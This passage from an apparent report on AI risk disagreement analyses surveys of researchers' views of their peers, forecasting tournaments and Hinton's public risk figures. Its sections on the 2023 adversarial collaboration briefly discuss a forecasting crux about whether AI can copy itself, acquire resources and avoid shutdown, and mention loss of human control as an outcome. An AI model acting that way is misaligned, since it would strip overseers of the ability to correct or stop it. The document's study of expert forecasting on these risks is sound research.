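Neither measure works very well for a continuous quantity such as a probability, because someone has to decide where "worried" begins. *Conservative bias, selective political exposure and truly false consensus beliefs*, a study of German attitudes to political asylum, avoids this problem. It asked people what share of German society was more critical of asylum than they were and what share was more open, then compared their answers with their actual positions in the sample. Samir could similarly estimate what share of his colleagues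 put AI risk above his 20%. If he says half and the true figure is 30%, he thinks he is closer to the middle than he is.

### Climate scientists and medical staff

Some experts make this mistake about their own field. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* asked authors of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports for their own forecasts of climate outcomes and what they expected their peers' average forecast to be. Correlations between the two ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, compared with an average of 0.31 in the 115 earlier tests. Authors who expected either very high or very limited warming tended to think, wrongly, that their forecasts were close to the community average. According to the study, this could make them too confident when they speak for climate scientists in general.

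The correlations don't show how much of the reliance on one's own opinion was justified. They may also arise partly because scientists who respect their peers adopt the forecasts they believe those peers hold. But whatever the cause, the authors at the extremes were mistaken about where they stood relative to their peers.

Experts can also underestimate how many people share their views. In *Beliefs about Vaccinations*, people from a medical school and members of the public estimated how many people in the general population would agree with various statements about vaccination. The study used nearly the same measure as Krueger and Clement but found correlations of the opposite sign. The average correlation between people's own agreement and their errors was −0.54 for the medical group and −0.29 for the public, so both groups underestimated how many people agreed with them.

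The choice of topic may explain part of this. If nearly everyone agrees with a statement, people can underestimate agreement by much more than they can overestimate it. Krueger and Clement left out statements with more than 80% or less than 20% agreement.

The medical group was also estimating the opinions of outsiders. In an earlier study by Krueger and Zeiger, people overestimated how much the general population and their own sex agreed with them, but did not do so for the other sex. If doctors think of the public as unlike themselves, they may expect more disagreement than there is. The same could happen between camps in the AI risk dispute. A safety researcher might overestimate how many other safety researchers agree with her risk estimate, and underestimate how many machine-learning engineers do.

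## What AI researchers believe about one another's views

In a few surveys, AI researchers have given both their own views and their guesses about their colleagues' views. The answers show how accurate those guesses are, and could also help detect egocentric bias.

### Language researchers in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these surveys, which covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out.

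The idea came from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who surveyed their profession in the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. They suspected that the received wisdom in a field reflects "what most people think most people think", which may differ from what most people think. So they also ran a metasurvey, in which philosophers guessed how the profession would answer. Michael and colleagues put both kinds of question in one questionnaire instead of running a separate metasurvey, so they had each person's guess and that person's own opinion.

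Respondents said whether they agreed with 32 statements about natural language processing (NLP). They couldn't choose a neutral answer, but they could say that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough. They then guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Researchers counted as active if they had at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. Of the 480 people who finished the survey, 327 were active researchers, about 5% of the 6,323 in the field.

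The table gives some results from the version that Michael and colleagues published in 2023. They calculated the average guess by treating each range as its midpoint, so 20–40% counts as 30%.

| Statement | Average guess | Actually agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI and its risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
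| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 57% | 73% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods will be enough to solve any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on other disciplines | 53% | 82% |

Respondents' average guesses about one another's views on AGI and catastrophe were almost exactly right, although individual errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The catastrophe statement is only that an outcome at least as bad as nuclear war is plausible, so it doesn't match this report's definition of AI risk. Some respondents complained that even this threshold was too high and said they would have agreed with a milder statement.

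Researchers misjudged one another's views most on scaling, which means training bigger models with more data and computing power. Of those who took a side, 17% thought scaling would be enough, but the average guess was 47%. Most of this error must have come from the 83% who disagreed. Even if everyone who thought scaling would be enough had chosen the top range, the others would have had to guess about 38% on average to produce the overall figure. They therefore thought, on average, that at most about 62% of the field agreed with them.

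The guesses were also too close to an even split on most other statements. Thirty of the 32 statements had a majority on one side, and the average guess underestimated that majority on 26 of those 30. Michael and colleagues suggest that people may guess closer to 50% when unsure, or that public arguments make some questions look more divided than they are.

Researchers who knew nothing about their field except their own opinion should have guessed that two-thirds of it agreed with a statement if they agreed themselves, and one-third if they disagreed. They would then have chosen 60–80% or 20–40%, respectively. Across the 32 statements, their average guesses would have missed by about 10 percentage points, while the real average guesses missed by about 12. Whatever the researchers had learned about their colleagues made their guesses more accurate on AGI and catastrophe, but not over the whole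 survey.

### Loud voices and a lopsided sample

Michael and colleagues think researchers may have formed their impressions of one another's views from a vocal minority. Enthusiasm for scaling was prominent in 2022, and someone who read about it every day could easily have concluded that half the field shared it. More than three-quarters of the respondents followed NLP on Twitter.

But some of the apparent errors may come from the sample. Respondents guessed the views of all active NLP researchers, and the survey team compared the guesses with the answers of the 327 who took part. Of these, 73% worked in academia and 58% lived in the United States, although only 35% of the association's members lived there. Among respondents, 82% of those in academia and 58% of those in industry agreed that private firms have too much influence on the field. The average guess was 61%, which looks much too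 low compared with respondents' own answers but might be close to the truth for all active NLP researchers if a larger share of them work in industry.

An unrepresentative sample can't easily explain the result on scaling. The guess of 47% would be right for the whole target group only if about 49% of the researchers who didn't take part agreed with the statement, nearly three times the share among participants. It also doesn't explain why people underestimated support for drawing on other disciplines, since 68% of the respondents in industry were in favour and the average guess was only 53%.

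Michael and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their guesses. Those who were completely confident had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, and those who were slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5.

This comparison is weak evidence about overconfidence. Only 5% of respondents (about 16 people) were completely confident, and they did significantly worse than just one of the four other groups. If confidence made no difference, four independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference nearly a fifth of the time. The completely confident respondents also skipped 11% of the guesses, while the slightly confident skipped 5%, so the two groups weren't judging quite the same statements.

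It is safer to conclude that confidence was not a sign of accuracy. If Michael and colleagues also measured these errors from the midpoints, none of the groups did well, because anyone who chose 40–60% for every statement would have missed by about 17 points on average, less than even the best group did.

### Alignment researchers in 2024

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) asked similar questions of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The three work at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research itself. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each statement came in two forms, one beginning "I think" and the other "I think the alignment research community as a whole believes".

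The researchers guessed their colleagues' research preferences fairly accurately. As a group, they were most enthusiastic about evaluations (tests of what AI systems can and will do) and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). They were less keen on having AI systems solve the alignment problem, and least keen on theoretical work. Their guesses about the community followed the same order.

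AI researchers judged one another's views on AGI less accurately. Most of them didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought the research community did. They made the same kind of mistake about superintelligent AI.

They also expected the community to see safety work as incompatible with work that makes AI more capable, but the community leaned fairly strongly the other way. They expected a lukewarm response to the idea that alignment should become more multidisciplinary, but more than 55% agreed with it. The NLP researchers had made a similar mistake two years earlier about their colleagues' interest in other disciplines.

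Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong. They report that the respondents included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and several safety organisations, and that 18% were leading or helping to lead one. But researchers who don't read the site had little chance of taking part, and nobody can calculate a response rate for an open post. The number of eligible respondents is also unclear. Berg and colleagues promised \$40 to charity for each eligible person and list donations of \$3,720, enough for 93 people. They say that stricter rules about whom to include wouldn't have changed the main results.

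The agreement scale makes the mistakes hard to measure. Suppose a researcher believes that 55% of her colleagues expect AGI within five years. Given the statement that the community as a whole believes this, she could reasonably choose "somewhat agree", or the neutral answer because the community is nearly evenly split. If 45% actually expect it, her guess is only 10 points off, but her answer could make it look as if she had misread the field completely. The NLP survey avoids this problem by using percentage ranges.

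### Predicting a survey on AI risk

Neither survey included a question about how likely people's colleagues thought a catastrophe was. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, gave people a chance to guess this in May 2021. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations, or who had recently left OpenAI. Both were about how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was that humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. In the second, it was that AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended.

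There were 44 responses. The first question had a mean of about 30% and a median of about 20%, and the second had a mean of about 40% and a median of about 30%. Both questions cover more than extinction or loss of control, so these figures are not estimates of AI risk in the sense used here.

Before publishing the results, Bensinger described the survey and invited predictions. One forecaster answered about 4% to the first question himself, and predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% among respondents. He correctly expected the MIRI staff to be far more worried than the others, but he underestimated how worried both groups were. He guessed a mean of 40% for MIRI and 7% for everyone else. Among people who gave an affiliation, the actual means were 70% and about 19%.

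He had thought carefully about his 4% estimate. He was uneasy that it was well below what he expected from people who knew much more about the subject. He kept it partly because he thought the survey would overrepresent MIRI, and partly because he also gave weight to the opinions of people outside the field.

Another forecaster, whose own answer was 20%, predicted a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. The true median was 20%, so he would have done better to assume the typical respondent agreed with him. He later wrote that he had forgotten why he expected others to be less worried than he was.

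Bensinger, who was known to put a high probability on AI risk, had also made a prediction. In 2017 he estimated that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than 10% to a claim much like his first question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 (58%) technical and strategy researchers who named one of the five gave more than 10%. At least two of the other eight answered exactly 10%, but counting them would raise the figure only to 68%. Bensinger thought opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but accepted that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

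A man who was very worried about AI overestimated his colleagues' worry, while a forecaster who was much less worried underestimated it. Egocentric bias would produce this pattern. But the forecaster at 20% also guessed too low, and three people who chose to publish their predictions can't show a tendency in any larger group.

The right answer was itself uncertain. At around the same time, another team surveyed 75 people from a partly overlapping set of organisations and found a mean of 23% and a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. By that survey, a guess of 10% for the median would have been correct. Its figures were lower than Bensinger's even though its definition included misuse, which should have raised them. Bensinger and his readers couldn't fully explain the difference, although MIRI staff, who were especially worried, made up more of his sample (5 of the 27 who gave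 an affiliation, against 1 of 43 in the other survey).

In its *Metasurvey*, AI Impacts invited readers of its blog to fill in a copy of one of its questionnaires by guessing the experts' median answer to each question. It told them to guess instead of giving their own answers, so their guesses alone can't show whether they were projecting their own views onto the experts.

### A newer question about intelligence

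The survey of NLP researchers is now more than four years old, and the survey of alignment researchers is more than two years old. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of asking researchers about their peers, but their question was narrower. They asked respondents what "intelligence" requires, and how far other researchers in their field shared the same notion of it. They got complete responses from 303 people in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025.

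About 45% of respondents thought more of their peers would agree with their view than disagree, 20% thought they were in the minority, and 35% weren't sure. The gap between the first two groups needn't reflect a bias, because most people are in the majority on most questions.

They do seem to have had a good deal in common. From a list of ten criteria for intelligence, 86% chose generalisation, 83% adaptability and 83% reasoning, so at least half must have chosen all three. Højer and colleagues found no significant difference between research areas in these choices. Some of the 20% may therefore have been more typical than they thought. But people could agree on these three criteria and still differ about the other seven, and the question didn't define how much agreement counts as sharing a notion.

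Højer and colleagues also found that about 71% of respondents didn't consider current language models intelligent. They didn't ask anyone to guess this figure. Doing so would have matched the 2022 survey more closely and might have shown whether researchers had come to know each other's views better.

### Has anyone shown egocentric bias among AI researchers?

These results show that researchers sometimes misjudge opinion in their field, but they don't show egocentric bias. The survey teams don't report whether people who held a view gave higher estimates of its support than people who rejected it.

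The result on scaling shows how little an average reveals. All three of these patterns would give the average guess of 47% that Michael and colleagues found:

| Possible pattern | Average guess by the 17% who agreed | Average guess by the 83% who disagreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes the same mistake | 47% | 47% | 0 |
| People lean towards their own view | 70% | 42% | 28 points |
| People who agree feel isolated | 30% | 50% | −20 points |

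Berg and colleagues say they paired their statements partly to look for results like the false consensus effect, and they report that the community "significantly mispredicts its own views". But the mistake about AGI is the opposite of what simple projection would produce. If alignment researchers had assumed that their colleagues agreed with them, most would have guessed correctly that the community didn't expect AGI within five years. Instead, most thought the community held a view that they themselves rejected.

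They could still have had an egocentric bias. Suppose that 30% of them expected AGI within five years and guessed that 75% of the community did too, while the rest guessed 55%. The average guess would be 61%, about twice the true share, and the two groups' guesses would still differ by 20 points. Those who didn't expect AGI soon would wrongly think they were in the minority, but each group's guess would still lean towards its own opinion.

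The surveys collected the data needed to check whether respondents' guesses about their peers' views vary with their own views. Michael and colleagues collected an opinion and a guess from nearly every respondent. They report how opinions correlated with one another and how they varied with job, gender and location, but not how guesses varied with opinions. Berg and colleagues compare the community's views with its guesses only as two overall distributions, but they have published their anonymised data, so anyone can compare guesses by the guesser's own view.

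Højer and colleagues have published their data too, which would allow a slightly different test. Only 23% of their respondents thought intelligence requires embodiment, meaning a place in a physical environment. If this minority were as likely as the other respondents to say most of their peers shared their view, they would resemble the climate scientists with extreme forecasts who thought they were close to the average.

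Researchers with opposite opinions could give different estimates of how common an opinion is without being biased. But two who know the views of the same ten randomly chosen colleagues should differ by only about 8 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points would be hard to justify if everyone had the same information.

But researchers don't all have the same information. In the NLP survey, 61% of respondents in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Suppose each region had the same number of researchers, and everyone assumed the whole field was like their own region. People who agreed with the statement would then estimate its support about 9 percentage points higher on average than people who disagreed, because more of them would be American. Everyone would be relying too much on their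 region, but nobody would be giving extra weight to their own opinion. To test for egocentric bias, an analyst would therefore have to compare people who work in similar places and, ideally, find out whom they talk to.

Egocentric bias among AI researchers remains unproven, though it would be surprising if they were free of it, since psychologists have often found the false consensus effect in other groups. But these surveys don't support a general rule that researchers should shift their guesses about the field away from their own opinions. In 2022, the large majority who doubted that scaling would be enough would have guessed their colleagues' views more accurately by giving more weight to their own.

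## What experts did when they met informed dissent

The surveys of language and alignment researchers show how well people guess their colleagues' views, but not what people do once they know those views. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge forecasts, has examined that second question twice. Both times it brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and gave them weeks or months to change each other's minds.

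### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pathogens or other threats. Over four stages, they worked in teams to refine their own forecasts, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. Scott Alexander wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that FRI offered rewards for arguments that persuaded others, for correct predictions about intermediate steps such as a small pandemic, and for correctly guessing what other participants would say.

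One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or reduce the population to below 5,000, by 2100. In a post written with FRI, Hadshar reports final medians of 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for the 29 AI experts who answered. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Neither question covers a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control to machines, so both are narrower than AI risk as this report uses the term.

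The debate did little to bring the groups together. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the course of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and that the groups were furthest apart on AI. If the groups had given each other equal weight, both medians would have ended up between 1.1% (the geometric mean of the odds) and 1.7% (the simple average). In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, FRI asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts, and according to Alexander, they mostly didn't.

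But the participants may not have argued about AI very much. In an account Alexander quotes, Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that the tournament spread efforts to persuade too thinly over 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central ones, such as when AGI would become dangerous. Another participant, commenting under FRI's announcement, remembered waiting more than a week for feedback from a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous people. A third participant had wanted to set up calls to discuss the assumptions behind people's disagreements.

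The rewards also gave participants a reason to persuade others but little reason to change their own forecasts. No one could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, and on the long-range questions FRI scored how well participants predicted other people's forecasts. A superforecaster who moved from 0.4% to 2% would have earned nothing directly from the change.

Dropouts make it even harder to say how many people changed their minds. According to a reader's comment under the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If worried experts were more likely to stay, the experts' median could have remained high even if some who stayed became less worried.

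### Predicting other people's forecasts

Nobody will know for decades who was right about 2100, so FRI couldn't score those forecasts for accuracy and used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored highest. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) had recommended this method for subjects where feedback on accuracy is slow. FRI wanted to test whether skill at predicting other people's forecasts is an early sign of reliable long-range judgement. Hadshar cites evidence that people with this skill are also more accurate on short-range questions, but says it is unclear whether this extends to the long range.

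Superforecasters scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts, so the experts seem to have had no special insight into what their own group thought. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters may simply have known each other's opinions, since they are a fairly small social group and have discussed forecasts together a lot.

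According to FRI's announcement, the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Hadshar found the same pattern within each group. AI experts in the top fifth for predicting others' views had a median estimate of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

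There is only weak evidence that the people who understand the debate best worry least. The top fifth of the AI experts was just five people, and egocentric bias could also produce part of the pattern. Suppose two experts assume that everyone agrees with them. One puts the risk at 1%, so her predictions are within about 2 percentage points of both medians. The other puts it at 20% and misses both medians by at least 17 points. The first gets a much better score, although neither knows anything about other people's opinions.

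Projection can't be the whole explanation. If people had merely projected their own views, the best predictors would have been those whose own estimates fell between the two medians, but the best predictors' estimates were typically below both. FRI could check how much projection contributed by testing whether participants' errors leaned towards their own forecasts.

### What had happened by mid-2025

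By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts on those questions with the outcomes, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and experts. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

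Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
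| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had started out trusting the two groups equally on AI progress should now favour the experts, probably by odds close to what a single question would give, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. The odds would be about 65 to 1 if the four questions were independent, but they aren't, because anyone who underestimated language models would have got all four wrong.

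Experts did worse than superforecasters on some questions about climate technology, where both groups expected too much. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tonnes among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. The experts also expected more progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were more accurate. That accuracy may be partly due to a tendency to expect a lot from one's own field.

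These results weaken each side's claim to know better. Superforecasters ask people to trust them because of their record of accuracy, but they had no overall advantage over experts in the tournament and made larger errors about AI. The experts can say that they anticipated AI progress somewhat better, though they gave the four outcomes an average probability of only 24.6%. Neither group can claim that the most accurate forecasters agree with it, because FRI found that the correlations between short-range accuracy and long-range risk estimates were all close to zero.

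That last result doesn't show that good judgement is irrelevant to AI risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A person's score on such questions is probably a poor measure of how well they understand AI.

Agreeing about AI progress wouldn't have removed the disagreement about extinction, either. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

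### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 FRI tried again, with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 concerned participants, all experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. The researchers chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them doesn't measure how divided the field is.

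Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and talked online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. This closed a fifth of the gap in percentage points. The groups converged less in relative terms, since the concerned median was 250 times the sceptical one at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Under the equal weight view, both groups should have ended up at the same figure, either 12.6% by simple averaging or 1.8% by the geometric mean of the odds.

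Some participants changed their estimates for reasons unrelated to the other side's arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered theirs, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics and the concerned participants could summarise each other's arguments well, both during the project and in later surveys, so they hadn't simply misunderstood each other. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Karger says that people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the topic and that he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have made them agree. His estimate of time spent fits the sceptics better than the concerned participants, most of whom spent less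 than that.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which in this project were questions whose answers would change their estimates. Events would usually settle these questions by 2030. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by about 5%.

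The expected narrowing is so small partly because the sceptics didn't expect the alarming answer. According to Karger, they gave it about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They therefore had a 1% chance of moving up by 0.9 percentage points and a 99% chance of moving down by about 0.009 points, so their expected movement was less than 0.02 points, even though the alarming answer would raise their estimate tenfold. To account for this, the Forecasting Research Institute is exploring a measure of how far each side would move if the other side were right about how likely a crux is.

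The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned participants 40%. They also agreed that AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (90% and 88%). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

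Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. The agreement about the danger is only partial, though, because the broader question includes outcomes that many people would survive, and two people can give similar overall estimates while fearing different outcomes.

### What the two sides contradict each other about

Opponents who never meet seem to disagree about much the same things. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments, including unstated premises, from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They sorted the premises into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. On existential risk from AI, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and compared each optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. In 82% of these pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The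 figure was 37% for AI's effects on jobs and 26% for its effects on human relationships.

Experts disagreed about existential risk mainly because they made different forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they differ on how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. This matters for the debate about peers because they contradict each other about what will happen, so at least one of them is mistaken. If they differed only in their values, neither would have reason to adjust his forecast.

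Across all the interviews, guests left about a third of their causal claims unstated, so a listener can hear a conclusion without hearing the step she would reject. However, Koçak and colleagues used language models to infer the missing steps, and had two people check the results for only thirty speakers. They also note that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that led them to their opinions.

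Rosenberg and colleagues found more general differences behind the forecasts. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when large mammals died out after humans reached new continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI tended to do the same for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is.

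### Why so few people moved

The participants may just have been stubborn. One reader of FRI's announcement wondered whether strong team identities had encouraged "tribal stubbornness" in the tournament. Participants in the 2023 project described their opponents' arguments fairly, which counts against the crudest form of this explanation. But people can describe an argument perfectly and still refuse to be swayed by it, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far motives other than finding the truth kept participants from changing their views.

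Or the participants may have allowed for the dissent before they met. The sceptics in 2023 could have known from the tournament that AI experts gave much higher estimates, in which case hearing this again gave them no new reason to change their own. This could explain why the gap didn't shrink, but not why it existed, because if each side had already given the other's view equal weight, they would have started from the same number. If a sceptic reached 0.10% by taking a weighted average of his own estimate and an opponent's 25%, the opponent's estimate got a weight of at most 0.4%, even if his own was zero. Rules that combine odds allow a larger weight, but equal weight would still have left no gap.

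A tiny weight makes more sense if the participants didn't regard each other as peers, and there are some signs of this. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Still, participants in the 2023 project were prepared to learn from other people's opinions. For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because such a change would mean that surprising new information had come to light, so responding to it isn't quite the same as deferring to a peer who has disagreed all along.

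Alexander partly deferred to the tournament's experts, but his main reason for not deferring further was doubtful. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and after reading the results he lowered it to 20–25%, roughly a third of the way to the experts' 3%. He stopped there mainly because he thought the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, were the same bad ones he had heard many times. Under the independence principle he can't count this against the sceptics, because they dispute his opinion of those arguments. He also suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the case for AI extinction before, which was a better reason because he could have checked it without deciding who was right.

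A steadfast philosopher could say that the participants didn't have to change their estimates even if they were peers, but a permissivist who says so must accept estimates 170 times apart as equally reasonable. Both groups can't be justified on Kelly's total evidence view either. If the evidence supports something near 20%, the sceptics should have moved by far more than 0.02 points, and if it supports something near 0.1%, the concerned participants should have come down much further.

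For the 2023 project, the most likely explanation is that the two groups started from different assumptions about the world, so neither thought the other equally likely to be right. If so, they were in much the same position as Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and nearly everything connected with it. This would make the groups' behaviour understandable but wouldn't justify it, because the assumptions are part of what they disagree about. The tournament doesn't support this conclusion, because many of its participants may barely have discussed AI with anyone who disagreed.

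### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could test these explanations by asking participants a few questions before any debate. What is their first-order view, and what is their considered credence? What do they think the other group will say? And if they turn out to disagree with someone from that group, who is more likely to be right? The researchers could then show the other group's numbers to some participants and its arguments to others, and leave the rest alone. Each explanation predicts a different combination of answers and reactions:

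| Explanation | Who is likelier to be right if we disagree? | Reaction to the other group's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| They had already allowed for the dissent | Both equally | They move only if the numbers differ from what they had guessed |
| They don't see each other as peers | Me | They hardly move, but do respond to surprising numbers from people they trust |
| They are steadfast on principle | Both equally | They hardly move even when surprised, but respond to good arguments |
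| They are stubborn | Any answer | They hardly move, and also ignore evidence that they had said would change their minds |

FRI may already be able to run part of this test, because tournament participants predicted each other's forecasts as well as giving their own. If they had already allowed for the dissent, those who guessed the other group's figure correctly should have kept their forecasts, while those who guessed badly should have changed theirs when they learned the actual figure.

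Stubbornness will be easier to detect by 2030, because participants in the 2023 project said how far they would change their estimates if a crux turned out one way or the other. If METR finds that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, a sceptic who said he would go from 0.1% to 1% but stays at 0.1% will have failed by his own standard. So will a concerned participant who said he would become less worried if no such finding came by 2030 but remains just as worried.

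FRI announced in 2025 that it was preparing a panel of experts who would repeatedly forecast AI progress. A panel can show whether people's estimates converge, but its members also react to the news, as the concerned participants did after GPT-4. A Delphi study like the one from late 2025 comes closer to isolating the effect of other people's views, because participants answer again soon after seeing a summary of the group's views. Even then, they may change their answers only because they have had longer to think. To find out, researchers would have to ask some randomly chosen participants to answer again without seeing the summary.

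## How an expert should report a view that colleagues dispute

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's two projects barely changed their estimates after weeks of argument. An expert in that position still has to decide what to tell a journalist or minister who asks how likely a catastrophe is, a question to which Geoffrey Hinton has given two answers.

### Hinton's two figures

In March 2023 a CBS interviewer asked Hinton to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity. He laughed, said it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, and would add only that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote* (2023). Later that year the New Statesman asked him for the strongest argument against his own position. Marginal Revolution's *What does Geoffrey Hinton believe about AGI existential risk?* (2023) quotes his reply, which began with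 LeCun's opinion, "Yann thinks its rubbish". He then gave one of LeCun's reasons, that a system must act on the physical world to understand it, and rejected it because astrophysicists can't act on black holes.

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, Hinton said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. He said he doesn't give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure allowing for "the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20%.

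The higher figure is his first-order view, and the lower one looks like his considered credence. But he may have meant that he still believed the higher figure and thought it immodest to say so in public. If he did move to 10–20%, he gave his colleagues' views a great deal of weight. If the people he knows average 16%, as AI Impacts' respondents did in 2023, even a final figure of 20% gives his own view a weight of at most about one-ninth.

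People have since quoted Hinton's two figures separately. Currier (2024), *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, reproduces a December 2024 Guardian story that reported a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades. The headline presented this as a change of mind, although he had given METR the same range six months earlier. On CBS in 2025 he gave 10–20% for AI eventually taking control from humans. He called it a wild guess and, in TechSpot's account, didn't mention that it allowed for other people's views. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives only the figure above 50%. A reader who saw both numbers could easily conclude that Hinton had contradicted himself.

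The event and the period his estimates cover also keep changing. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, his figure is 20% for catastrophic outcomes within 20 years.

### What experts say most researchers think

Hinton was at least talking about his own beliefs. Experts also make claims about the whole field, and in the spring of 2023 people on opposite sides of the AI risk debate made conflicting claims about it.

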